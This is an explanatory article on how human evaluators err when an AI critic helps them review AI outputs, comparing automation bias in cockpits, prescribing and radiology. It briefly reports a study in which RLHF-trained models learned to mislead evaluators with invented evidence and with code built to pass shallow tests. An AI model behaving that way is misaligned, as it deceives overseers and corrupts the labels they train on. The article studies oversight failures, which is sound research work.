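# Errors of omission and commission when humans evaluate AI outputs with critique assistance

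## How people review AI outputs with the help of a critic

In critique-assisted review, a person, the evaluator, reads a task and an AI model's answer to it. A second AI model, the critic, reads the same texts and lists the flaws it finds in the answer. The evaluator decides which criticisms are correct, looks for flaws the critic missed, and scores the answer. Researchers developed this procedure for work that people judge poorly on their own, such as long summaries and computer code.

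An evaluator who uses a critic's list of flaws to review an AI answer can make two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to report a real flaw that is missing from the list. A commission error is endorsing a listed flaw that the answer does not have. Either error can distort the evaluator's score, and developers often go on to use such scores for other purposes.

### Human judgements as training labels

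Developers train AI models on human judgements of their outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method, people rate a sample of a model's outputs. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict these ratings, called labels, because paying a person to rate every output during training would cost far too much. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its outputs earn high predicted ratings. Training therefore doesn't penalise flaws that evaluators regularly overlook, and it tends to remove sound practices that they regularly mark down. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes the situation as getting worse, because outputs grow longer and more complex with each generation of models while oversight still ultimately depends on human judgement.

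Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied how people judge AI outputs when short of time. They used RLHF to train one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. The training barely changed how often the models were right, but evaluators believed them more often. In one of the two passage experiments, evaluators approved 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The share of wrong programs they approved rose by 18.3 percentage points.

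The outputs give some idea of why. The passage model learned to defend wrong choices with selected or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed more thorough ones. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote only two or three simple tests per program, and the researchers built the training reward to imitate that habit. Both models were small even for 2024 and the time limits were tight, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The mechanism is more general because it requires only that raters reward answers for looking right.

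People still miss errors when they have more time to review. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI hired code reviewers with a median of five years' experience programming in Python. The reviewers spent around fifty minutes on each answer and still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than AI critics did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge (of a particular software library, for example), and then to the difficulty of some bugs. Other outputs are even harder to judge without help. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) mentions machine code, the layout of a corporate network, and the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects appear long after the rating is due.

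### Why a critic should help

The case for critics starts from the observation, made in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), that verifying a bug in code is easier than finding one. Someone searching for bugs has to consider every line and every way it could go wrong, while someone told that line 5 fails on a certain input can run line 5 on that input. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds this into its definition of a critique, which must pair a claim with enough evidence for a verifier to check it, such as a counterexample or a failing test. Without such evidence, much of the advantage may be lost. McAleese and colleagues warn that reviewers may struggle to validate a critique that makes obscure claims.

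The asymmetry has some experimental support, though it is weaker than it first looks. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, gave multiple-choice exam questions to 32 people with bachelor's degrees. Participants answered some questions directly. On others, they saw two people's answers and wrote a critique before choosing. On a third set, they saw two answers and two critiques and had to judge the critiques. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91% across these stages, while the time per question stayed around fifteen minutes.

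Part of that gain comes from having more people's work to look at. To adjust for this, the researchers compared each stage with a majority vote among several people at the stages below it, so that the total effort matched. The mathematics figures then became 82%, 87% and 91%, and on an English reading test judging critiques had almost no advantage over writing them (60.9% against 60.8%). The unadjusted figures are arguably closer to the situation of an evaluator with an AI critic, who spends no effort on producing the critique. But the critiques in this study came from people of about the same ability as the judges, and an AI critic's ability may differ from the evaluator's.

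The asymmetry also applies only to flaws that someone has reported. An evaluator can check a reported flaw by looking in one place, but to check that a list of flaws is complete, they have to search the whole answer, which is the work the critic was supposed to save them.

Critics are also part of a larger plan, recursive reward modeling, which Leike and colleagues described in 2018. People train a first model on a task they can judge unaided, use it to help them judge a more capable second model on a harder task, and then use the second model as the helper for the next. McAleese and colleagues call critique the first step of this plan. Leike and colleagues left open whether a helper's mistakes would grow from one step to the next or could be reduced.

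### One review, step by step

In two published studies from OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues asked evaluators to criticise summaries, and McAleese and colleagues asked them to criticise code.

The evaluator and the critic both receive the task and the answer, and the critic writes a list of criticisms. In the code reviews, the critic quoted part of the answer in each entry and commented on what was wrong there. In the summary reviews, the critic wrote eight criticisms. Software removed the duplicates and sorted the rest by the critic's estimate of how helpful each one was. The evaluator also saw these estimates. Each entry is a flag, whether or not the flaw it reports is real. A false flag reports a flaw the answer does not have, and an unflagged flaw is a real flaw that the critic does not report.

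Next, the evaluator keeps, edits or deletes each flag. In the summary reviews, the evaluator's list started empty, and a "use" button copied a flag into it for editing. In the code reviews, the critic's comments were in the evaluator's response from the start. An evaluator who did nothing about a flag therefore rejected it in the summary reviews but endorsed it in the code reviews.

The evaluator then adds any flaws that the critic left out. This is the only step that can catch them, and the critic's list gives no direct help. In the code reviews, evaluators added comments less often than they kept or deleted the critic's.

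In the last step, evaluators of summaries marked the severity of each flaw, from minor to critical, and rated the answer from 1 to 7, where 7 was perfect. The code reviews ended with the finished list, which other reviewers then assessed. In a training pipeline, the evaluator's rating would become the label.

### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure the quality of a critic's list of flaws. Recall is the share of the real flaws that the critic flags, and precision is the share of the critic's flags that report real flaws. Suppose a batch of answers contains 20 real flaws and the critic raises 25 flags, of which 15 each report a different real flaw and 10 are false. Recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. The evaluator could then make an omission error by missing any of the five unflagged flaws, or a commission error by accepting any of the ten false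 flags.

Researchers usually have to measure precision and recall separately. To measure precision, experts check which of the critic's flags are correct. Measuring recall requires knowing every flaw in the material, which nobody does for real documents, so experimenters plant flaws, called seeded flaws, and count how many the critic reports. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports both figures for an AI checker of published AI research papers. Human researchers examined 316 flags from 60 papers and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 seeded mistakes, with a higher rate for formulas (66.7%) than for running text (55.9%).

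Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested more recent critics by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers and running eleven AI systems and settings on them between March and June 2026. The best caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. The best system wrote 512 comments. It is unknown how many of the comments that didn't identify a planted error were false flags, because the papers already had flaws of their own. Critics may also catch natural errors at a different rate than planted ones, which Litvak considers the test's most important limitation.

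### A worked example

The review below is invented, but its task is real. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, set it for programmers in a security experiment. A Python function must take a path and return an open file, but only if the file lies inside the directory "/safedir". An AI model answers:

```python
import os

def open_safe(path):
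    full = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    return open(full)
```

The function first works out the absolute path, which stops the simplest trick: "/safedir/../secret" becomes "/secret", and the test rejects it. Two flaws remain.

**Flaw A** is that the test checks only whether the path begins with "/safedir", so "/safedir-old/x" passes even though it is in a different directory.

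**Flaw B** is that the function does not resolve symbolic links, which are file system entries that point to another file or directory. If "/safedir/notes" is a link to a password file outside the directory, the link's path passes the test and the function opens the password file.

The critic raises two flags. In the first, it reports flaw A and gives "/safedir-old/x" as evidence. In the second, it says the function must close the file before returning it, which is false because the task asks for an open file. The second flag still sounds reasonable because closing files is good advice in most code. The critic does not report flaw B. Its recall and precision on this answer are both one out of two.

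The evaluator tries "/safedir-old/x", sees the file open, and keeps the first flag. The evaluator also keeps the complaint about closing, which matches a familiar rule, and adds no further flags. Missing flaw B is an omission error, while endorsing the complaint about closing is a commission error.

The first error makes the answer look better than it is, and the second makes it look worse. Here they may cancel and leave the score about right, because the evaluator counted two flaws and the answer has two. But the list of flaws is still wrong, and a programmer who followed it would fix A, leave B unfixed, and give every caller a closed file.

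Researchers have seen similar cases. Perry and colleagues found that their AI assistant's code for this task often checked whether the path started with "/safedir" but typically did not determine where the path led. Only 12% of participants with the assistant wrote a secure solution, compared with 29% of those without it, and participants with the assistant mishandled symbolic links more often. McAleese and colleagues show an answer by GPT-4 that has both flaws. Their critic, CriticGPT, caught both in a single comment. It also criticized the code for opening the file only for reading, although the task had never mentioned other uses.

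A critic with higher recall would miss fewer flaws like B, but an evaluator who relied on it might stop looking for the ones it still missed. A critic with higher precision would make fewer complaints like the one about closing, but the evaluator might check those few less carefully.

Overall accuracy can hide such shifts. Shi and colleagues tested other kinds of AI assistance, one of which split a question into parts and filled in most of the answers for the rater. Across 3,957 items, three-person panels were 62.5% accurate without help and 64.5% accurate with this method. On the items the AI model itself got wrong, they were 36.2% accurate without help and 21.8% accurate with it. The comparison is observational and involved no critic, so it leaves open which of the two errors matters more when a critic helps people judge AI answers, and whether that changes as critics improve.

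## Omission and commission errors in cockpits and clinics

In the 1990s, researchers studying airline cockpits applied the existing terms omission error and commission error to mistakes people make with automated decision aids. These aids are computers that monitor a system such as an engine, warn the crew of problems and often recommend a response. The aviation industry and its regulators were introducing them to reduce human error. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who worked with NASA, suspected that the aids were also causing a new kind of error, and tested this in a series of experiments.

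### Definitions and a proposed common cause

*Automation*, Skitka's final report on this work for NASA, defines an omission error as failing to notice a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it. A commission error is following an aid's directive or warning without checking it against other available information, or even though other information contradicts it. In a 1996 book chapter, Mosier and Skitka had proposed one cause for both errors, automation bias, which they described as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A pilot who takes this mental shortcut assumes that nothing is wrong when there is no warning, and treats any warning as a complete diagnosis of the problem.

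The word "because" in the first definition makes omission errors hard to count. Pilots miss some problems even without an aid, so a missed problem is an omission error only if the pilot would have caught it unaided. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that works without the aid. The definition of a commission error doesn't distinguish people who never look at the other evidence from people who look at it and side with the aid anyway. Both definitions also assume that people can check the aid against reliable instruments. Evaluators of AI answers rarely have any, so the definitions need some adjustment for critiques.

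### Errors with and without an aid

In the first study in the NASA report, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons whenever a gauge moved into a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The other half had only the map and the gauges.

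Each student flew eight flights of a little over eight minutes, with 100 events in total. The aid was right about 88 of them. It gave no message about six and a wrong directive on another six. Skitka warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the other instruments were always accurate. A student who checked the instruments every time could have avoided both kinds of error.

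| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six without a message | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. This difference is strong evidence that the aid caused most of the misses. If anything, the measure is lenient, because Skitka counted an event as missed only if the student pressed no button, not if they pressed the wrong one.

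The report contradicts itself on how often aided students responded to the unannounced events. They missed an average of 2.44 in six, which is a response rate of 59%, but Skitka's discussion puts their accuracy at 65%. The other totals support the lower figure. Adding the 3.56 unannounced events that students noticed and the 2.08 wrong directives that they resisted to their 83.03 ordinary successes gives exactly 88.67, the overall score. The 65% is probably the rate of commission errors (3.92 in six), misreported as accuracy. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a news report on the journal version, correctly gives 65% as the error rate in response to false prompts, and reports that students missed 41% of events with the aid and 3% without it.

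Skitka did not compare commission errors between the groups, because students without an aid had no directive to follow, but the totals allow a rough comparison. Subtracting the unaided group's other successes from its overall score leaves about six correct responses on the six events on which the aid was wrong. Students who had only the instruments apparently handled these events almost perfectly, so the aid caused nearly all of the 3.92 errors. Only one aided student followed none of the wrong directives, and almost a quarter followed all six.

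Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) write in the journal abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* that participants without the aid outperformed those with it on a monitoring task. That is true of the events the aid failed to announce, but the aided students did better over all 100 events. They gained about eleven correct responses where the aid was right and lost about six where it failed. At these rates, the aid would have stopped improving overall performance once it failed on about one event in five, although people may well watch more closely when an aid fails that often.

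The students' errors did not come from thinking the aid infallible, since on average they guessed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Students who believed that following the aid made them more accurate, or that it relieved them of responsibility for monitoring, made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer errors. Skitka interprets this last result as showing that the students with the most faith in the aid made the fewest errors. That seems to be a mistake, since errors correlated negatively with estimated failures.

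In an interview with Aviation Today, Skitka suggested several reasons for the errors. People prefer to make as little effort as possible, they work less hard in a group than alone, they feel less responsible for a shared task, and they tend to defer to authority, which a computer can seem to have. Most of these reasons would also apply to a human assistant. The study compared people who had an automated aid with people who had no aid, but not with people who had a human helper, so it does not support Skitka's conclusion that automation bias is unique to automated settings.

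Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system gave a false alert of an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, then said in a questionnaire that the alert alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. The gap between what they said and did suggests that just telling people to check may not achieve much.

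### A second person, training and a reminder to verify

Skitka's second study tested some remedies on the same simulated task. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. The second member of a pair worked on multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, but shared responsibility for monitoring. A second person might catch more errors, but two people who share a task might each make less effort. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive from the aid.

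The students also received one of three kinds of training. Skitka told one group that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group that they must. The third group was also told to verify, and learned that people with decision aids tend to miss events the aid does not announce and to follow wrong directives. Their training included how to avoid both errors.

None of these measures affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. Commission errors averaged 3.25 out of six, and only the training reduced them. Students who had learned about the two errors made 2.59, compared with 3.31 for those only told they had to verify and 3.84 for those told they could. The first two groups were both told to verify, so the gap between them is probably due to the explanation of the errors. The instruction alone, the "Verify" prompt and the second crew member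 had no reliable effect.

The improvement was about a third, and students with the best training still followed 43% of the wrong directives. It is also unclear why the training failed for omission errors, which it had covered just as explicitly. One plausible reason is that a directive prompts people to remember the warning and check the gauges. They get no such prompt when an aid fails to give a message it should have given, so avoiding omission errors requires watching the gauges the whole time.

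Making people accountable for their performance had a similarly limited effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) tried this with airline pilots and found no significant change in performance. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this was an after-the-fact analysis, and it may only show that careful pilots also feel accountable.

### Not looking, or looking and not believing

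The students who followed wrong directives may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and trusted the aid more. A designer can address the first problem by making the other evidence more prominent, but that won't help if people see the evidence and dismiss it. Skitka tried to separate the two explanations with written scenarios that put the computer's message and the gauges side by side, so that nobody could overlook either.

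In the first scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke in flight. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing, and the student had to choose which engine to turn off. Each student made this choice 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges (50%, 80% or 90%) and with an airport nearby or far away. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges, so a student without a general preference would average zero.

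The average was 0.01. Two further scenarios, about a car with possible engine trouble and an overheating nuclear reactor, averaged −0.01 and 0.04. When the engine scenario gave the two sources different reliabilities, most students followed the more reliable one. Skitka concluded that people do not discount evidence from instruments in favour of a computer, and that students made commission errors in the simulator because they did not look at the instruments before acting.

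One weakness of this argument by elimination is that choosing calmly between an 80% source and a 90% source on paper is unlike deciding within seconds while steering. A person who weighs stated percentages sensibly might still dismiss a gauge in the middle of a flight. The averages also hide differences between people. In the engine scenario, one cluster of students leaned towards the computer and another towards the gauges.

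The scenarios did reveal a different bias, towards action. In the car and reactor scenarios, one source indicated that action was needed and the other that it was not, and students tended to follow the first. In the reactor scenario, the average was 0.36 towards the computer when it recommended a shutdown, and 0.38 towards the gauges when they indicated one. This tendency varied with the risks. Students preferred to stop the car when the neighbourhood was safe but not when it was dangerous, and they were keenest to shut down the reactor when a mistake could release radioactivity. In the simulator, most wrong directives recommended action when the gauges indicated that none was needed, so a preference for action may explain some of the commission errors there.

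Later experiments recorded what people looked at. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, simulated a space capsule's life-support system. When a fault occurred, an aid proposed a diagnosis, which participants could check by clicking on tanks, flow meters and graphs. Each click showed a reading for ten seconds. The software logged the clicks, so the researchers could tell whether a participant had opened all the readings needed to test the diagnosis.

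In the first experiment, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis after a long run of correct ones, and 18 engineering students accepted it. Seven of them had not opened all the necessary readings, but eleven had. The main difference was that students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent much longer than usual on each reading, while those who accepted it kept to their normal pace.

In the second experiment, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student had responded to a wrong diagnosis and asked what the readings had been. Eleven of the 88 students accepted the diagnosis. Of those eleven, six had not opened all the readings they needed, four had opened them but could not report them correctly, and only one could describe the contradictory readings but had followed the aid anyway. Three of the four who misreported remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when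 the flow had been far below normal. The pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing." This third explanation for commission errors complicates Skitka's conclusion, because people who look at the evidence can still fail to take it in. Eleven cases are too few to estimate how common each explanation is. Memory is also an imperfect test, since someone who knowingly dismissed a reading might misremember it a moment later. But the viewing times from the first experiment also support this explanation, because a person weighing a contradiction would normally take longer.

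Findings like these support the account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Earlier researchers had treated automation bias as a decision bias, a tendency to give the computer's advice too much weight. They had studied complacency, which is poor monitoring of an automated process, as a separate problem. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. On this view, people with a good aid shift their attention to other things, so they miss what the aid fails to announce and check its advice incompletely or without concentrating. Skitka's scenario studies had led to a similar view, that omission and commission errors are both at root failures of vigilance.

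Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This is consistent with Skitka's result, in which training reduced one of the two errors but did not eliminate it. Seeing an aid fail may work better than explanation. In the second life-support experiment, 9 of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail once. Students who had seen a failure also kept checking the aid more thoroughly, even as their trust in it recovered.

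### Both errors in electronic prescribing

Reviewing an AI answer is more like checking a document than flying, because the reviewer has a single task and more time. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, studied such a task. They counted both omission and commission errors in the same cases and compared them with a baseline without an aid. The participants, 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees, used a simulation of the software that hospital doctors use to prescribe medicines.

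Each student worked through nine invented cases. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which the patient should not have received under any circumstances. The software gave no alerts in three cases and a correct alert about the dangerous medicine in another three. In the other three, it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and a false alert about a safe one. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the alerts against a standard drug reference available in the software.

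Prescribing the dangerous medicine was an omission error, and leaving out a safe medicine because of a false alert was a commission error. In cases without a false alert, the researchers counted how often students left out the corresponding safe medicine anyway.

| Alerts | Prescribed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
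| Faulty | 77.8% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts helped a great deal. Compared with cases without alerts, faulty alerts raised omission errors by 28.7 percentage points and commission errors by 56.9 points, making commission errors almost nine times as common. Lyell and colleagues write these increases as "28.7% more" and "56.9% more", so readers who take them as relative increases will underestimate both.

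With faulty alerts, omission errors were 13.5 points more common than commission errors. Lyell and colleagues tested this difference separately for simple cases, interrupted simple cases, and complex cases, and it was statistically significant only for the interrupted ones. The difference is also a poor measure of the alerts' effect, because students without alerts already missed about half of the dangerous medicines but rarely left out a safe one. The increase over this baseline was twice as large for commission errors as for omission errors.

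Even that comparison is a little unfair, since omission errors had less room to increase. If every student who would have erred without alerts also erred with faulty ones, then faulty alerts misled 56% of the students who would otherwise have caught the dangerous medicine and 61% of those who would otherwise have prescribed the safe one. On this measure the two errors are about equally serious, so whether one is worse depends on how one treats the baseline.

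The design also makes it hard to separate the causes of the two errors. The missing alert and the false alert always occurred in the same case, and every case contained exactly one dangerous medicine. A student who accepted the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. Some omission errors may therefore have resulted from the false alerts, and an experiment that varied the two faults independently could test this.

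Neither the interruptions nor the complexity of a case significantly affected errors with faulty alerts. The researchers suspect that their complex cases were not much harder than the simple ones, because students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both. The result still matters for the attentional account of automation bias. Many researchers had held that the bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, as pilots do, but these students made many errors of both kinds without a competing task.

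Lyell and colleagues point out that these rates should not be applied to hospitals. The participants had little experience of prescribing, and no patient could come to harm. The alerts were also faulty in half of the cases with alerts, which may have made some students warier than they would be with a more reliable system.

### Radiologists as second readers

In a more recent clinical study of breast screening, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either an AI system or another radiologist had already marked. They could accept, dismiss or add marks, much as an evaluator can with a critic's flags. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second reader missed it too in 32 of 52 readings (62%). When the first reader had raised a false alarm, the second reader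 accepted it in 201 of 394 (51%). These figures combine AI and human first readers. The radiologists never read the images without a first opinion, so the study cannot establish how many of these errors the first opinion caused. Some of the 32 missed cancers were probably hard to see.

The same study gives reason to doubt that automation is to blame. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI system as if it came from a radiologist, mainly because the second readers rejected more of the AI's false alarms. They also corrected more errors when they knew who or what the first reader was (19.1% against 13.6%). Sossavi and colleagues describe this as contrary to the usual concerns about automation bias. This is one study with four second readers, and its unusually high share of cancers may have made them more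 vigilant. But it suggests that people may defer to any earlier opinion, and sometimes less to a machine's than to a colleague's.

Later researchers have questioned the explanation more than the errors, which appear in all of these experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of automation bias to attention, and Lyell and colleagues consider it unclear which proposed causes are real and under what circumstances. Too much trust also does not explain every mistake people make with an aid. In the prescribing experiment, students overrode correct alerts and prescribed the dangerous medicine in 8.3% of cases. In the screening study, second readers dismissed 13 correct marks on cancers, all made by the AI system.

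## Defining and measuring the two errors in critique-assisted review

Skitka's definition of an omission error depends on why the person missed the problem, which nobody can tell from a single review. It is simpler to count both kinds of error by outcome and then estimate how many the critic caused.

### Two conditional rates

The unit to count is one possible flaw in one answer, such as the claim that the file-opening function in the earlier example does not resolve symbolic links. Three facts about it matter: whether the flaw is real, whether the critic flagged it, and whether the evaluator's finished list includes it. The error rates are then conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

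- Omission rate = P(evaluator does not report the flaw | the flaw is real and unflagged)
- Commission rate = P(evaluator reports the flaw | the flaw is not real and the critic flagged it)

If evaluators miss 12 of 20 unflagged flaws, their omission rate is 60%. If they endorse 3 of 10 false flags, their commission rate is 30%. The number of errors also depends on how many flaws the critic leaves unflagged and how many false flags it raises. In a batch with five unflagged flaws and ten false flags, these rates would produce three errors of each kind, so the counts can be equal even when one rate is twice the other.

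The three facts combine into eight outcomes:

| The flaw is | The critic | Evaluator reports it | Evaluator does not report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | flagged it | Accepted true flag | Rejected true flag |
| Real | did not flag it | Flaw found independently | Omission error |
| Not real | flagged it | Commission error | Rejected false flag |
| Not real | did not flag it | Evaluator's own false report | Nothing to record |

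Rejecting a true flag is a separate mistake from omission and commission errors. The evaluator's final list is missing a real flaw, as it is after an omission error, but here the critic pointed out the flaw and the evaluator rejected the flag. Making evaluators more sceptical could reduce commission errors but lead them to reject more true flags. Not all researchers make this distinction. Lyell and colleagues counted it as an omission error when a student overrode a correct alert, so their use of the term covers two cells of this table.

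The last cell has no natural count, because the number of flaws an answer does not have is unlimited. Researchers can therefore count an evaluator's own false reports per answer, but they cannot turn that count into a rate like the other two.

### Excess error and the unassisted baseline

Evaluators also miss flaws and make false complaints when they have no critic. Excess error is the part the critic adds:

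- Excess omission = omission rate with the critic − rate at which unassisted evaluators miss the same flaws
- Excess commission = commission rate with the critic − rate at which unassisted evaluators report the same nonexistent flaws

Either figure can be negative. A critic that deals with the easy flaws might leave the evaluator more time to find the others.

A radiology experiment shows how much the baseline can matter. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had five radiologists judge the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, first without AI and then three times with invented results that they believed came from AI systems. These results were wrongly "Normal" for four patients with lung cancer and wrongly "Abnormal" for eight patients without it. In the session where the wrong results caused the most errors,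 the radiologists failed to recommend a follow-up scan in an estimated 33.0% of their judgments of the four patients with cancer, and recommended an unnecessary one in 86.0% of their judgments of the eight without it.

Commission errors look far more common in these figures mainly because the radiologists already made many of them without AI. In that session, they recommended unnecessary scans for 51.4% of the second group and missed only 2.7% of the first. With AI, omission errors rose by 30.3 percentage points and commission errors by 34.6, which is almost no difference given how few cases and readers there were. The session without AI always came first, so the comparison assumes that the radiologists' habits stayed the same over several months.

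The baseline for omission error has to be the unassisted miss rate on the same flaws the critic missed, because critics do not miss flaws at random. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 real flaws and the critic flags 80 of them. The 20 it leaves out are mostly subtle. Unassisted evaluators miss 50 of the 100 flaws, including 16 of those 20. With the critic, evaluators miss 17 of the 20. Their miss rate on these flaws rises from 80% to 85%, so the critic adds five percentage points of omission error. Comparing the 85% with the general miss rate of 50% would wrongly put the increase at 35 points.

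This overlap in difficulty exists at least in fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that unaided raters were 71.3% accurate on sentences the study's AI model judged correctly and 61.5% on those it got wrong. The raters had not seen the model's verdicts, so assistance cannot explain the gap of about ten points.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by removing flags at random. When the critic has found a flaw, half the evaluators see the full list and the other half see the list without that flag. Comparing the second group's miss rate for that flaw with the rate among people who have no list shows how an incomplete list affects evaluators. The drawback is that the critic can find all of these flaws, and people may respond differently to the subtler ones it actually misses.

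For commission errors, the baseline depends on the form of the task. Radiologists who must answer yes or no often give the wrong answer unaided. Someone writing an open-ended list of flaws unaided is much less likely to invent the same false complaint as the critic, and Skitka regarded commission errors as logically impossible without an aid. The baseline is still worth measuring in critique-assisted review because some false flags repeat common misconceptions, and a few programmers would probably complain about the unclosed file unprompted.

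Many researchers use each person as their own baseline instead. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients, showed them an AI system's advice, and let them change their answers. They counted over-reliance only when someone abandoned a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, calls the same event a "negative consultation" and recommends using it to isolate automation bias from other biases.

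This method works well for commission errors but badly for omission errors. Evaluators must review the whole answer before they see the critic's list, so an incomplete list can't discourage them from making that first search. If the evaluator and the critic both miss a flaw, they agree, and von Felten and colleagues exclude cases of agreement because such cases can't be used to measure reliance. The only omission error the method can still detect is when an evaluator finds a flaw, notices that the critic did not flag it, and withdraws the finding.

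*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which tested how people use AI advice to identify aircraft, has a similar gap. It measured only commission errors because participants had no chance to correct anything before seeing the experimental treatment. A separate group of evaluators who never see a critic provides a baseline for both errors but requires more people.

### What pooled over-reliance scores hide

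Research on AI advice usually measures errors more coarsely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported over-reliance (how often people accepted wrong advice). The scoring method they call traditional counts any wrong decision after wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Jain and colleagues avoid this by comparing assisted raters with unassisted ones on the items where the AI was wrong.

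But in a review, "the AI was wrong" can mean either that the critic missed a flaw or that it reported one that doesn't exist. Suppose two evaluators, Ines and Omar, each judge 200 answers, and every answer either is sound or has one serious flaw. The critic is right about 160 answers, misses the flaw in 20, and flags a false one in the other 20.

| | Ines | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 160 answers the critic got right | 150 | 150 |
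| Unflagged flaws missed, of 20 | 16 | 4 |
| False flags endorsed, of 20 | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on all 200 answers | 85% | 85% |
| Errors on the 40 answers the critic got wrong | 50% | 50% |

The last two rows are identical, yet Ines has an omission rate of 80% and a commission rate of 20%, and Omar has the reverse. A model trained on Ines's labels would be rewarded for answers with hidden flaws, while one trained on Omar's would be penalised for sound answers. Ines needs to search more for herself, and Omar needs to check what the critic reports.

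The pooled score also changes with the critic. Suppose a more cautious critic is also wrong about 40 answers, but misses 36 flaws and raises only four false flags. If Ines and Omar behave as before, Ines errs on 74% of these answers and Omar on 26%. A researcher who looked only at over-reliance would conclude that Ines had become more gullible and Omar less so.

Terms borrowed from signal detection theory, the statistical study of how people tell signals from noise, can add to the confusion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. If a critic mistakenly reported that an answer was sound and the evaluator believed it, that would count as a false alarm, even though the evaluator had missed a flaw.

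There is evidence that the direction of a mistake matters, although it comes from AI evaluators rather than human ones. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to look for security vulnerabilities in C and C++ functions and gave them notes from a program-analysis tool. Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present, and others that an existing check was missing. False assurances reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

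Liu and Gao also found that plain accuracy obscured this pattern, because some models flagged nearly every function and false alarms could hardly change their verdicts. They therefore measured how far each false note moved verdicts towards its own claim, compared with a true note about the same operation. Seven models they had not used to develop this measure showed the same asymmetry. People may behave differently, but testing this requires a study that separates the two kinds of wrong assistance.

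### Where the cockpit comparison breaks down

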